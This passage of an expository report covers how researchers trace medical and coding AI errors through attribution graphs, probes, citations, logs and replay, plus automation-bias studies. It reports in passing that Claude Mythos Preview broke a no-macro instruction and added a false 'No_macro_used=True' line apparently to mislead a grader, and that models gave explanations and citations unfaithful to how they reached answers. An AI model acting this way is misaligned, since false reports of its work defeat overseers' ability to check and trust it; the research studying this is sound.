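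where a_s is the activity of s and w(s→t) is its influence on t within the stand-in. The finished graph runs from the words of one prompt, through the active features, to the output token. Researchers usually group similar features by hand to make it readable. They then suppress some of the features in the original model to check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

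In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to Barez and colleagues, the model used some features that resembled entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and others that calculated the sum. One route estimated the size of the answer, while another worked out exactly that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. If the estimate is 88 to 97, for example, only 95 is in that range and ends in 5.

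When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method correctly justifies the answer of 95, but according to the graph, it is not how Claude reached it. Nobody could have discovered this by checking the steps in Claude's explanation, because they are all correct.

Anthropic has since studied arithmetic in a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An attribution graph indicated that it had calculated the answer while reading the question, and that features for numbers ending in 91 had outweighed one for the tool's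 92. Claude's answer was correct in this case, but in a dosing assistant the same mechanism could override a correct calculator with a wrong estimate.

The researchers got their first clue from a new method, the natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model turns a list of activations into a written description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activations from that description. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding them accurately. The descriptions are much easier to read than a graph, but they often contain false details, so the researchers used the graph to check this clue.

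### Diagnosis and triage

Lindsey and colleagues also mapped how Claude 3.5 Haiku made a diagnosis, a case that *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) examines. The prompt described a pregnant patient with signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, a known sign of the condition. In the graph, the symptoms in the prompt led to features for preeclampsia, which led to the suggestion. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits its alternative diagnosis of a biliary disorder. The intervention makes this a good causal explanation, but it covers only one answer, which was correct.

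Larger studies cover many cases but explain each one in less detail. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, ran 11 open models on up to 8,617 hospital discharge notes. They sorted the notes into 17 disease groups, such as circulatory or respiratory, by the main billing code a trained coder had assigned to each note. The best single features identified a note's group with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in Gemma models.

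The researchers then added the direction for the correct group to the activations while the models chose among the 17 groups. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.1 to 7.8 percentage points, although for two of the models the margin of error included zero. The effect also depended heavily on the layer. In one Qwen model, it was more than ten times larger at some layers than at others where the disease group was almost equally easy to detect, so how well a probe detects a group is a poor guide to where an intervention will work.

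In a more realistic test, three models wrote their own diagnoses for 1,624 notes each, and the same kind of steering produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases. The researchers chose each steering direction using the correct disease group, which in effect gave the model part of the answer. They argue that a hospital would often know the relevant specialty from the department. But steering towards the wrong group made the diagnoses worse, which would be a risk for a patient who develops a heart problem on an orthopaedic ward.

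In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) asked three open models how urgently the patients in 60 cases needed care. Gemma 3 4B was right in 55.0% of cases when it had to pick a lettered option and in 71.7% when it answered freely. Probes detected emergencies almost perfectly while each model read the case, with an AUC of at least 0.95. The AUC was lower when the model chose a letter, and for Qwen3-8B it was close to chance. This suggests that the difficulty arises when a model turns its reading of the case into an answer.

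But when the researchers intervened on internal features associated with the answer format in Gemma 3 4B, at most 2 of the 60 answers changed. In a simpler experiment, they reassigned the letters to the four options in every other possible order. Average accuracy rose to 69.8%, so the original layout accounted for most of the gap. The two larger models did better with lettered options than without, and reassigning the letters made little difference to their accuracy.

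### Attempts to correct missed emergencies

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to use internal information to repair errors. They tested two open models on 400 patient cases and messages, of which 144 described a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a cardiac emergency. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the hazards (45%), but a probe on its activations detected hazards with an AUC of 0.98. Steerling-8B, a model built around labelled medical concepts, flagged 51. The table shows the effect of changing the models' activations. The Steerling results cover only the 132 hazards in cases written by a physician.

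| Model and intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, suppress concepts linked to the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, set 20 hazard features to their level in detected cases | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, push layer 22 towards its state in detected cases | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
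| Qwen 2.5 7B, push layer 23 the same way, more strongly | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Basu and colleagues conclude that models hold near-perfect knowledge that current methods cannot reliably turn into correct answers. Their data support the claim about current methods better than the claim about near-perfect knowledge. The physician-written cases made up half the set but contained 132 of the 144 hazards, so a probe that detected only the source of each case would reach an AUC of about 0.83. The researchers also identified Qwen's warnings by searching for set phrases. A better search raised Qwen's measured detection rate from 45% to 73%, so the model had probably flagged about 40 of the 79 hazards first counted as missed.

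The best repair may look better than it is, because the researchers calculated its direction from the same cases they tested it on. The complete failure of the 20 features may reflect a weak autoencoder. The researchers trained it on activations from only 62,662 tokens, and it used an average of 1,455 features per token, which is far from sparse.

### Correct and vulnerable code

Repairing code by changing the model's internal activations has worked no better. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features related to correctness in Gemma-2-2b, a small open model, as it solved short Python problems. Steering with the most promising feature fixed 4.0% of the wrong programs and broke 14.7% of the right ones. Because the model got about 70% of the problems wrong, steering fixed roughly three programs and broke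 four out of every 100.

They recommend another feature as an alarm for wrong code, with an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines the share of wrong programs that the alarm catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. But because 70% of the programs were wrong, an alarm that always went off would also score 0.82. The feature's AUC was only about 0.6.

An ablation can show that a model needs a component without showing what the component does. In a further experiment, permanently removing the steering feature's direction from the model's weights broke 83.6% of previously correct programs, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated feature. The damaged output included comments and empty text in place of code, so the model may need this feature to write any program, correct or incorrect.

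In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) used 472 C and C++ functions to study how the same model judges whether code is vulnerable. They explain its judgments mainly through attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The heads that best distinguished safe from vulnerable functions were more active on the safe ones. The researchers infer that these heads detect signs of safety, such as a check on the size of an input, and that the model calls code vulnerable when they detect none.

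If these heads were safety detectors, disabling one should make the model call more code vulnerable. When the researchers disabled one of their top five, the model instead missed 38% of the vulnerable functions it had previously caught, while still recognising 95% of the safe ones. Disabling whole layers also mostly made it overlook vulnerabilities. These components clearly affect the verdict, but calling them safety detectors doesn't explain how. The experiments also covered only functions that the model had classified correctly, so they can't show why it overlooks a real flaw.

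The explanation does make a testable prediction. Al Atiiq and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide a vulnerability by adding irrelevant safety checks nearby. Researchers could add such checks to some known vulnerable functions, and neutral code of the same length to others, to see whether the checks fool the supposed detectors.

### Tracing a fault to its cause

The most convincing case of tracing a fault to its origin comes from outside medicine and code. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt entirely in English. Well before the model began its reply, natural language autoencoders produced descriptions in which the user's first language was "really" Russian. In one example the prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne".

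An explanation drawn from the model's activations led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They confirmed this by searching the training data, where they found such examples. Retraining the model without those examples would show whether that fixes the fault.

In another of their cases, Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code, in a program. The model used one anyway and added the line `No_macro_used=True`. Its visible output included no reason for this, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a presumed grader. A reviewer could see from the program alone that the line was false. The descriptions add a possible motive, which is much harder to verify.

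None of the medical or code studies here traced a wrong recommendation for a real patient, or a flaw in released software, to an internal cause and then repaired it, but some predicted model behaviour. In Gemma 3 4B, a probe predicted which triage answers would become right or wrong after a change of format, with an AUC of up to 0.80. *PSF-Med* (2026) examined features in MedGemma 4B, a medical model that also reads images, at the layer that best predicted when rewording a question would change the model's answer. A hospital could use predictions like these to send doubtful cases to a doctor, even without knowing why they were doubtful.

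Vaidyanathan and colleagues also predicted which of two answers clinicians would prefer, based on how active the relevant disease direction was while the model wrote them. The prediction was right for 56% of all pairs, which could be chance, and for 76% of the quarter of pairs with the largest differences. The raters were a surgical resident and a medical student, and all the cases came from one specialty.

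### Obstacles and replies

All of these methods require access to the model's weights or activations, so a hospital that uses a closed model such as Claude would depend on the provider to investigate a wrong recommendation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that evaluating a medical model's internal computation is as necessary as evaluating its answers. For closed models, providers would have to do this evaluation themselves or give auditors access to their systems.

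The labels given to a model's features are another weak point. *MedSAE* (2025) used a language model to name the features of a system that interprets chest X-rays, and concluded that medical experts still need to check the results. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders specifically for clinical text and scored how well each label matched the passages that activated its feature. One label, for the specificity of diagnostic tests, scored 0.94 out of 1, but such scores do not show that a feature influences a diagnosis. Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoid machine-written labels by using the codes that hospital staff already assign, though they note that staff sometimes copy codes from earlier visits or add them for billing.

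Some of the computation also remains unexplained. The autoencoders in the triage study failed to reproduce about 14% of the activations in the Gemma models and 34% in Qwen3-8B. Natural language autoencoders capture 60% to 80% of the variation. The cause of an error could lie in the missing part. The explanations from natural language autoencoders also contain false statements, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims recurring across several tokens were more likely to be true.

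Reading an attribution graph takes skilled work, and each graph covers only one prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". Other researchers expect automation to remove much of this work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to group the features in each graph. They tested it on questions such as the capital of the state that contains Dallas, where the model has to identify Texas before it can answer Austin. The groups included the relevant US state in 97 of 100 prompts. They then annotated 1,000 graphs automatically and had another model select those worth a person's attention.

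Their test had a known intermediate step to find, but nobody knows in advance which steps led to a wrong prescription. *ADAG* (2026) comes closer to that problem. It automatically describes graphs of harmful medical advice from Llama 3.1 8B, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes the summaries. Automation makes it practical to compare many prompts, but an investigator then has to check one model's explanation of another.

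Long outputs are even harder to explain, because each graph explains the choice of one token and a full account of a 10,000-token chain of thought could require thousands of graphs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* reduces the work by tracing selected tokens and combining the results for each sentence. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tracked their 17 disease directions through up to 2,000 tokens of generated text. This takes far less computation but can reveal only the influences they chose to measure.

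With an agent, the investigator must also find the right step to examine. A perfect graph of step 31 would trace the unsafe query described earlier back to the mistaken note from step 4, but by then the note is just text in the prompt. To learn why the agent wrote it, the investigator would need the activations from step 4, or the same model and input to recompute them.

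## Can cited sources and activity logs make an output traceable?

A hospital that can't inspect a model's internal workings can still log the model's inputs and outputs. Many medical AI assistants also cite sources, so a doctor can open the document cited for a claim. Logs and citations both make an output traceable, but even accurate ones may not show what caused it.

### How a citation gets into an answer

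Suppose the doctor asks what to prescribe for the 72-year-old woman with pneumonia. The assistant first turns her question into a search query, such as "mild pneumonia antibiotic older adult". A search program compares the query with thousands of short passages from guidelines and the patient's record. Keyword search favours passages that share uncommon words with the query. Semantic search converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers, q and d, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

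similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The software ranks the passages by score and pastes the top few into the prompt, each with a number. The model generates citation markers such as "[2]" token by token, like the rest of its answer, so it can write "[2]" whether or not passage 2 influenced the sentence.

The ranking step can easily exclude the allergy letter. The letter describes a rash and a collapse years ago and never mentions pneumonia, so it may score lower than a dozen passages about treating pneumonia.

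In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues had a language model choose sections of guidelines based on short summaries. The model found the right section more often than keyword or semantic search, and it returned fewer sections. *VerifAI* (2026) uses a separate model to check whether each cited abstract supports the claim. *MedCite* (2025) searches for sources before the model answers and adds citations afterwards. A source found only after the model has written its answer can justify the answer, but it can't have caused the model to give it.

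### Real papers, wrong claims

Older chatbots often invented references, but search has made this much rarer. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence returned for 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not check whether the sources supported OpenEvidence's claims. A real source may also be irrelevant to the question. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study in which OpenEvidence made dosing errors for a heart medication and summarised research that did not apply to a question about managing miscarriage.

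General-purpose models still make many mistakes in the references themselves. Shin and colleagues had three models write 270 cardiology reviews with web search, then compared the 8,050 references with PubMed, an index of medical papers. According to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), a summary of the study, there were problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Only 0.6% of the errors were completely made-up references. In 77%, a valid PubMed number led to a different article, so a reader who checked only that the link worked would have missed the error. An automated checker caught 60 of the 62 faulty references in a test set of 270.

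A source can also support a claim but be out of date. Zhang and colleagues' collection contains a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease alongside newer ones on blood pressure and cholesterol. A model could quote the 2019 text exactly and pass every check that the source supports the claim, even if a newer guideline had changed the advice. To catch this, a checker needs to know each document's date and whether another document has replaced it.

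### Checking answers claim by claim

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support.

More recent products still have this problem. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's AI Overviews, the Gemini-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In September 2026, the researchers submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. A classifier compared each cited statement with the pages cited for it. It could score only about half of the 24,060 statements, because the others either had no citation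 or cited pages that the researchers could not fully retrieve. After correcting for the classifier's errors, the researchers estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the scored statements. One overview advised keeping a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of its cited pages recommended.

A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without any citation. Overviews with no sources were more common for questions the researchers classed as high-risk (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

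GPT-4.1 graded the overviews' accuracy against the physicians' criteria, and the grades were unrelated to how well the sources supported the overviews. Errors in the two automated measures could have hidden a weak relationship. But there is good reason to expect the relationship to be weak, because a model can repeat a poor source faithfully or cite a poor source for a correct statement.

Zhang and colleagues set an easier task. They had GPT-4o mini, a small older model, write 222 questions based on four American guidelines. They gave 14 models the relevant sections and told them to support every claim with an exact quotation. Software checked the wording of the quotations, and a language model judged whether they supported every detail of the claim. The table's last column also counts claims whose missing evidence the judge found elsewhere in the sections provided.

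| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Fully supported by the quotations | Fully supported by the quotations or other text provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. Its quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose but did not mention 12 weeks. A doctor who glanced at it might assume it covered the timing too. Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, so its quotations had more to support, but it scored lower even on sentences of similar length. Telling the models that quotations must support every point helped most of them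 but did not close the gap.

Better searches may not prevent unsupported citations. *VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026) tested four models on 500 biomedical questions and found that the cited source supported the sentence in only 27% to 41% of sentence-citation pairs. Supplying the correct documents improved the answers but did not substantially improve the citations. These figures aren't directly comparable with Zhang's, because *VERICITE* used a different kind of judge and cited abstracts instead of quotations.

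In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers without knowing which system wrote them. OpenEvidence's win rate on source quality was 38.8 percentage points higher than its loss rate against GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But these physicians saw the answers without their citations, so the result isn't evidence that the sources supported the claims. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed little more than chance would predict on which was easier to verify. OpenEvidence also supplied the questions and sent out the surveys.

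### Did the source cause the claim?

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) distinguishes whether a source could support a claim from whether it caused the claim. The studies above address only the first question. Even when the sections given to Claude Opus 5 contain the missing detail about 12 weeks, the model may have learned it in training.

The simplest way to test whether a source caused a claim is to remove the source and run the model again. As with other perturbation tests, though, the model may repeat the claim even if the source contributed to it, because the claim also had another cause.

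Researchers can also test a source's influence by altering it. Suppose a guideline gives a dose of 500 mg, and a researcher changes it to 650 mg in a test copy. If the model then recommends 650 mg, it almost certainly took that figure from the passage, because its training would be unlikely to suggest it. This shows that the passage can determine the recommended dose, but it doesn't prove that the original answer depended on the passage, because the model might have recommended 500 mg without it.

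In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) altered source passages to see whether a model would change its citations. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered general-knowledge questions from five passages. They then copied four words from an answer into a passage the model had not cited for that claim and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

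The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but their test can't establish that. A citation that moves shows that a few matching words can attract it, but the model may still have taken Ledger's name from the Ledger article in the first run. A citation that doesn't move could also be unfaithful. Three search agents, trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers, did no better, though the experiment could have missed differences of less than about seven percentage points.

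Van Dort and Heuss looked for the cause inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They compared runs in which a one-sentence document answered the question with runs in which it was irrelevant, and copied activations between them. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The activations at the answer were not among the most influential. The model can therefore generate the citation through a process partly separate from the one that generates the answer. The documents were far simpler than a patient's record, and nobody has shown that current medical products work the same way.

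### A log of one recommendation

Anyone investigating the amoxicillin recommendation needs the exact material the model received, because the patient's record and the hospital's guidelines may have changed since. This table shows a log that would let an investigator reconstruct the event, with invented entries for the pneumonia patient.

| Item | What to record | Entry in this case |
|---|---|---|
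| Model version | Exact identifier and time; for a model the hospital runs itself, also the weights and software versions | A closed model's dated name |
| System instructions | Full text, including changes made by the hospital's software | "Follow the local antibiotic guideline. Be brief." |
| Input | The doctor's question and all patient data sent with it | A 72-year-old woman with mild pneumonia; allergy field empty |
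| Retrieved passages | Query, document versions, ranking, and the text inserted | Guideline ranked 1st; allergy letter ranked 9th; top five inserted |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, other settings and the random seed, if available | Provider's defaults; no seed |
| Tool calls | Every request and reply, in order | A request for kidney function; normal result |
| Output | Exact text, citations, and any reasoning or summary returned | Amoxicillin for seven days, citing the guideline |
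| Human edits and approval | Each change, with the person and time | Doctor shortened the course to five days and approved it |

From the log, the investigator can quickly see that the hospital had the allergy letter but the search ranked it ninth, so the model never received it. The log also shows that the doctor changed only the length of treatment, so the choice of drug came from the assistant. The cited guideline exists and recommends amoxicillin for patients who can take it, so the citation is genuine even though the advice is dangerous for this woman. If the log had kept only the five inserted passages, the investigator could not have told whether the search had ranked the letter too low or failed to find it.

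It doesn't show whether the letter would have changed the recommendation. To find out, the investigator could add the letter to the saved prompt and run the model 100 times. If the model recommended doxycycline in 98 runs, repairing the search would probably prevent most such errors. If it still recommended amoxicillin in 60 runs, the hospital would also need a separate allergy check. She could test the guideline's influence the same way, by leaving it out of the prompt.

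The provider may have added instructions that the hospital can't see, and the model's hidden reasoning may be unavailable. The approval record shows that the doctor accepted the recommendation, but not whether she opened the guideline or checked for allergies.

Software can make some checks on a log without medical judgement. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that investigate hospital records, calculates how many of the record identifiers cited in a report appear in the evidence retrieved during the same run. This exposes citations to notes the system never opened. A language model then judges whether the cited evidence supports each claim, concerns the right patient and hospital stay, and has consistent timing. A system could pass both checks without having used the cited notes to reach its conclusion.

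### When replay works

Replay means running the system again from its log. To reproduce an output exactly, the investigator needs the same weights, input text and random draws, and software that does the arithmetic in the same order. A hospital can arrange this in advance if it runs an open model, but it usually can't with a closed one, because the provider controls the sampling and may have changed or withdrawn the model.

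Replaying an agent's run needs extra care because a search or a query to the patient's record may return something different the second time. The replay should therefore use the saved replies instead of calling the tools again, which also avoids repeating actions such as sending a prescription. If the new run makes a request that the original never made, the log has no reply for it, and the replay has to stop or use a guessed reply.

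An exact replay can help determine whether part of a prompt changed a particular output, which repeated sampling can't do. Suppose a colleague's note in the prompt raises the probability that the model recommends amoxicillin from 48% to 58%. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "amoxicillin" if the number is below the probability. If the logged draw is 0.52, the note changed the recommendation, because the same draw without the note would have led to doxycycline. If the draw is 0.30, the model would have recommended amoxicillin with or without the note.

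Without knowing the draw, the investigator can only estimate that the note made the difference in about 10 of every 58 such recommendations. The method works less neatly for real answers, because they involve many draws and the result depends on how the software matches numbers to tokens. Even a perfect replay only repeats the event, so the investigator still has to change something to learn what mattered.

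### Which code did the model write?

The hospital's programmer faces a similar problem with the unsafe database query. Version control software, such as Git, records who saved each line and when, but not whether that person typed it, pasted it from a chatbot or accepted a suggestion in the editor. Some coding agents add a note to the commit message naming the model as a co-author. The note covers the whole change rather than specific lines, and a programmer can delete it.

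A more useful record would link each block of code to the model version, prompt and session that produced it, and keep the model's original text separate from later human edits. Suppose the model wrote a safe query with a placeholder, and the programmer replaced the placeholder with joined text to fix an error. A label reading "AI-generated" would lead an investigator to suspect the model, but the original text and the edit would show that the programmer introduced the fault.

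These records are hard to reconstruct later. People move code between files, reformat it and combine several commits into one, which can break the link to the original session. Software that guesses authorship from style is a poor substitute, because models are trained on human code and programmers copy patterns from models. Even a complete authorship record shows only where a line came from, and under safety standards developers may also have to show which requirement it serves.

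### Tracing an output to training data

Some of the causes of an output lie in the training data, which hospital logs don't contain. If the training text is public, an investigator can search it for passages that match the output. The Allen Institute for AI offers OLMoTrace to do this for its open OLMo models. A long, unusual match, such as a copied function with the same mistake, is good evidence that the model learned the passage from that source. A match for "amoxicillin is a usual first choice" is much weaker evidence, because thousands of documents may contain similar wording.

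Influence functions try to find important training examples even when the wording differs. They estimate how the probability of an output y would change if a training example z had counted slightly more:

influence of z on y ≈ ∇ log p(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ log p(z)

Each ∇ lists how a small change to any one weight would alter the probability of that text. H describes the curvature of the training error as the weights change together. A positive result means the example made the output more likely. For a model with billions of weights, H is too large to calculate in full, so researchers approximate it.

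The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected examples, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Retraining may also show no effect if the model can learn the same thing from thousands of other documents. For most closed models, only the provider has the data and weights needed for any of these methods. Anthropic needed that access to search for the mistranslated examples, described earlier, that made Claude reply in Russian.

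### Patient data in the logs

The log that best explains a recommendation is a detailed copy of part of a patient's medical record. It may contain notes about other illnesses, relatives and staff, and a breach of the stored logs could expose thousands of patients. Some laws require certain AI systems to keep logs, while privacy law may limit what a hospital can store and for how long.

Removing names and dates reduces the privacy risk but can also remove evidence of what caused the output. An investigator needs the allergy letter's date if the model treated the letter as outdated, or the patient's age if it adjusted a dose for age. Replacing the name with a code and keeping the key elsewhere preserves more of the evidence, although someone could still recognise a patient from an unusual history.

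A hospital could instead store links to the exact versions of the documents in the patient's record, which avoids keeping a second copy. The record system must keep old versions, because a link to the current allergy list no longer shows what the model received once someone corrects the list. The hospital can also save a hash, a short code calculated from a document, which would almost certainly differ if anyone changed the text. The hospital can use the hash to confirm that a surviving letter is the one the model received, but can't use it to recover a deleted letter.

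Hospitals can limit access to logs, record who opens them and delete routine entries sooner than those linked to an injury or complaint. But harm may become apparent only after the hospital has deleted the relevant entries as routine. If the hospital has also told the provider not to retain prompts, it may have deleted the only record of what the model received.

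## Do explanations help doctors, patients and programmers catch mistakes?

The log of the amoxicillin case shows that the doctor approved the drug and changed only the length of the treatment. The assistant had given her a justification and a citation with its recommendation. An explanation can help a reader notice a mistake or wrongly convince her that there isn't one.

### Automation bias and three measures of success

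Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation. It now also appears in American rules on medical software. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias causes. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a doctor has read the allergy letter and still accepts amoxicillin. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them, as when a doctor who usually asks about allergies skips the question because the assistant raised no concern.

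Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether people catch an AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI assistant is right in 80 of 100 cases. A doctor who always accepts its advice gets 80 cases right. Another doctor accepts 72 of the 80 correct recommendations and corrects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she gets 82 right. Their overall accuracy is nearly the same, but the first doctor catches none of the assistant's mistakes and the second catches half. Researchers therefore need to measure accuracy separately on the cases where the AI is wrong.

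Studies of explanations also need to measure how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. A doctor who feels unsure when she is wrong may look something up or ask a colleague, which can prevent harm even if the explanation didn't improve her first answer.

Many studies measure trust rather than whether explanations help people catch errors. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, for example, explanations raised dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses. Higher trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Such ratings, like the FeatureSHAP survey described earlier, measure how convincing an explanation is.

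### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports two experiments that measured all three outcomes. In the first, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs of moles and judged whether each mole was harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An image classifier also labelled each photograph. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier labelled 10 correctly and two incorrectly.

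Each participant saw one of four kinds of advice. One group saw only the verdict and the classifier's confidence. The other three groups also saw either a heat map of the image areas that contributed to the verdict, three similar images, or a plain-language explanation by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that reads images. The table shows how much the advice changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
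|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These changes are in percentage points, as is clear from the paper's statistical models, although the paper prints them with a percent sign. The written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. They made people more likely to follow the classifier, whether it was right or wrong. After statistical adjustment, wrong advice with a written explanation reduced performance by 4.8 points more than wrong advice alone, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 9.3.

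Written explanations still gave the highest overall accuracy because the classifier was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the effects in the table held at other error rates, written explanations would give higher overall accuracy than the bare verdict whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A developer could therefore report that explanations improve accuracy even though they make users worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Overall accuracy also counts every error equally, although missing a melanoma is usually much worse than worrying about a harmless mole.

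In one case, the classifier wrongly called an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma. The explanation applied real criteria for melanoma, including "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay reader could see some asymmetry in the mole but wouldn't know how much should worry her. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also made people's confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy.

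### Do doctors resist wrong advice?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed as many as three possible diagnoses. This was much harder than sorting moles into two groups. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7, but the difference between these gains could be due to chance.

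Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of explanation came with it. Xu, Hu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their average accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points, as lay people's did. A physician could also have deferred to the AI without lowering her score, by replacing her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

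The researchers also gave the same task to 320 medical students and classed a larger share of them than of the physicians as "deferential", meaning they were right only in cases where the AI was right. But someone who doesn't recognise a disease could count as deferential without having relied on the AI at all, so the difference between students and physicians may partly reflect knowledge.

More encouragingly, physicians who read written explanations were better at telling when to doubt themselves. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This difference includes the effects of both the AI's diagnosis and its explanation.

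Other experiments show that wrong advice can mislead doctors badly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Their accuracy was high to begin with, so the experiment could detect a large fall. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation of breast-imaging decisions, more training also strongly protected against automation bias.

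A trial with a language model produced a similar result. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half received sound advice, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. After adjustment, the group given flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

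According to *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* in NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the model. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may come from a lack of good advice rather than from bad advice. Still, the trial gives hospitals little reason to assume that trained doctors will reject a convincing error.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

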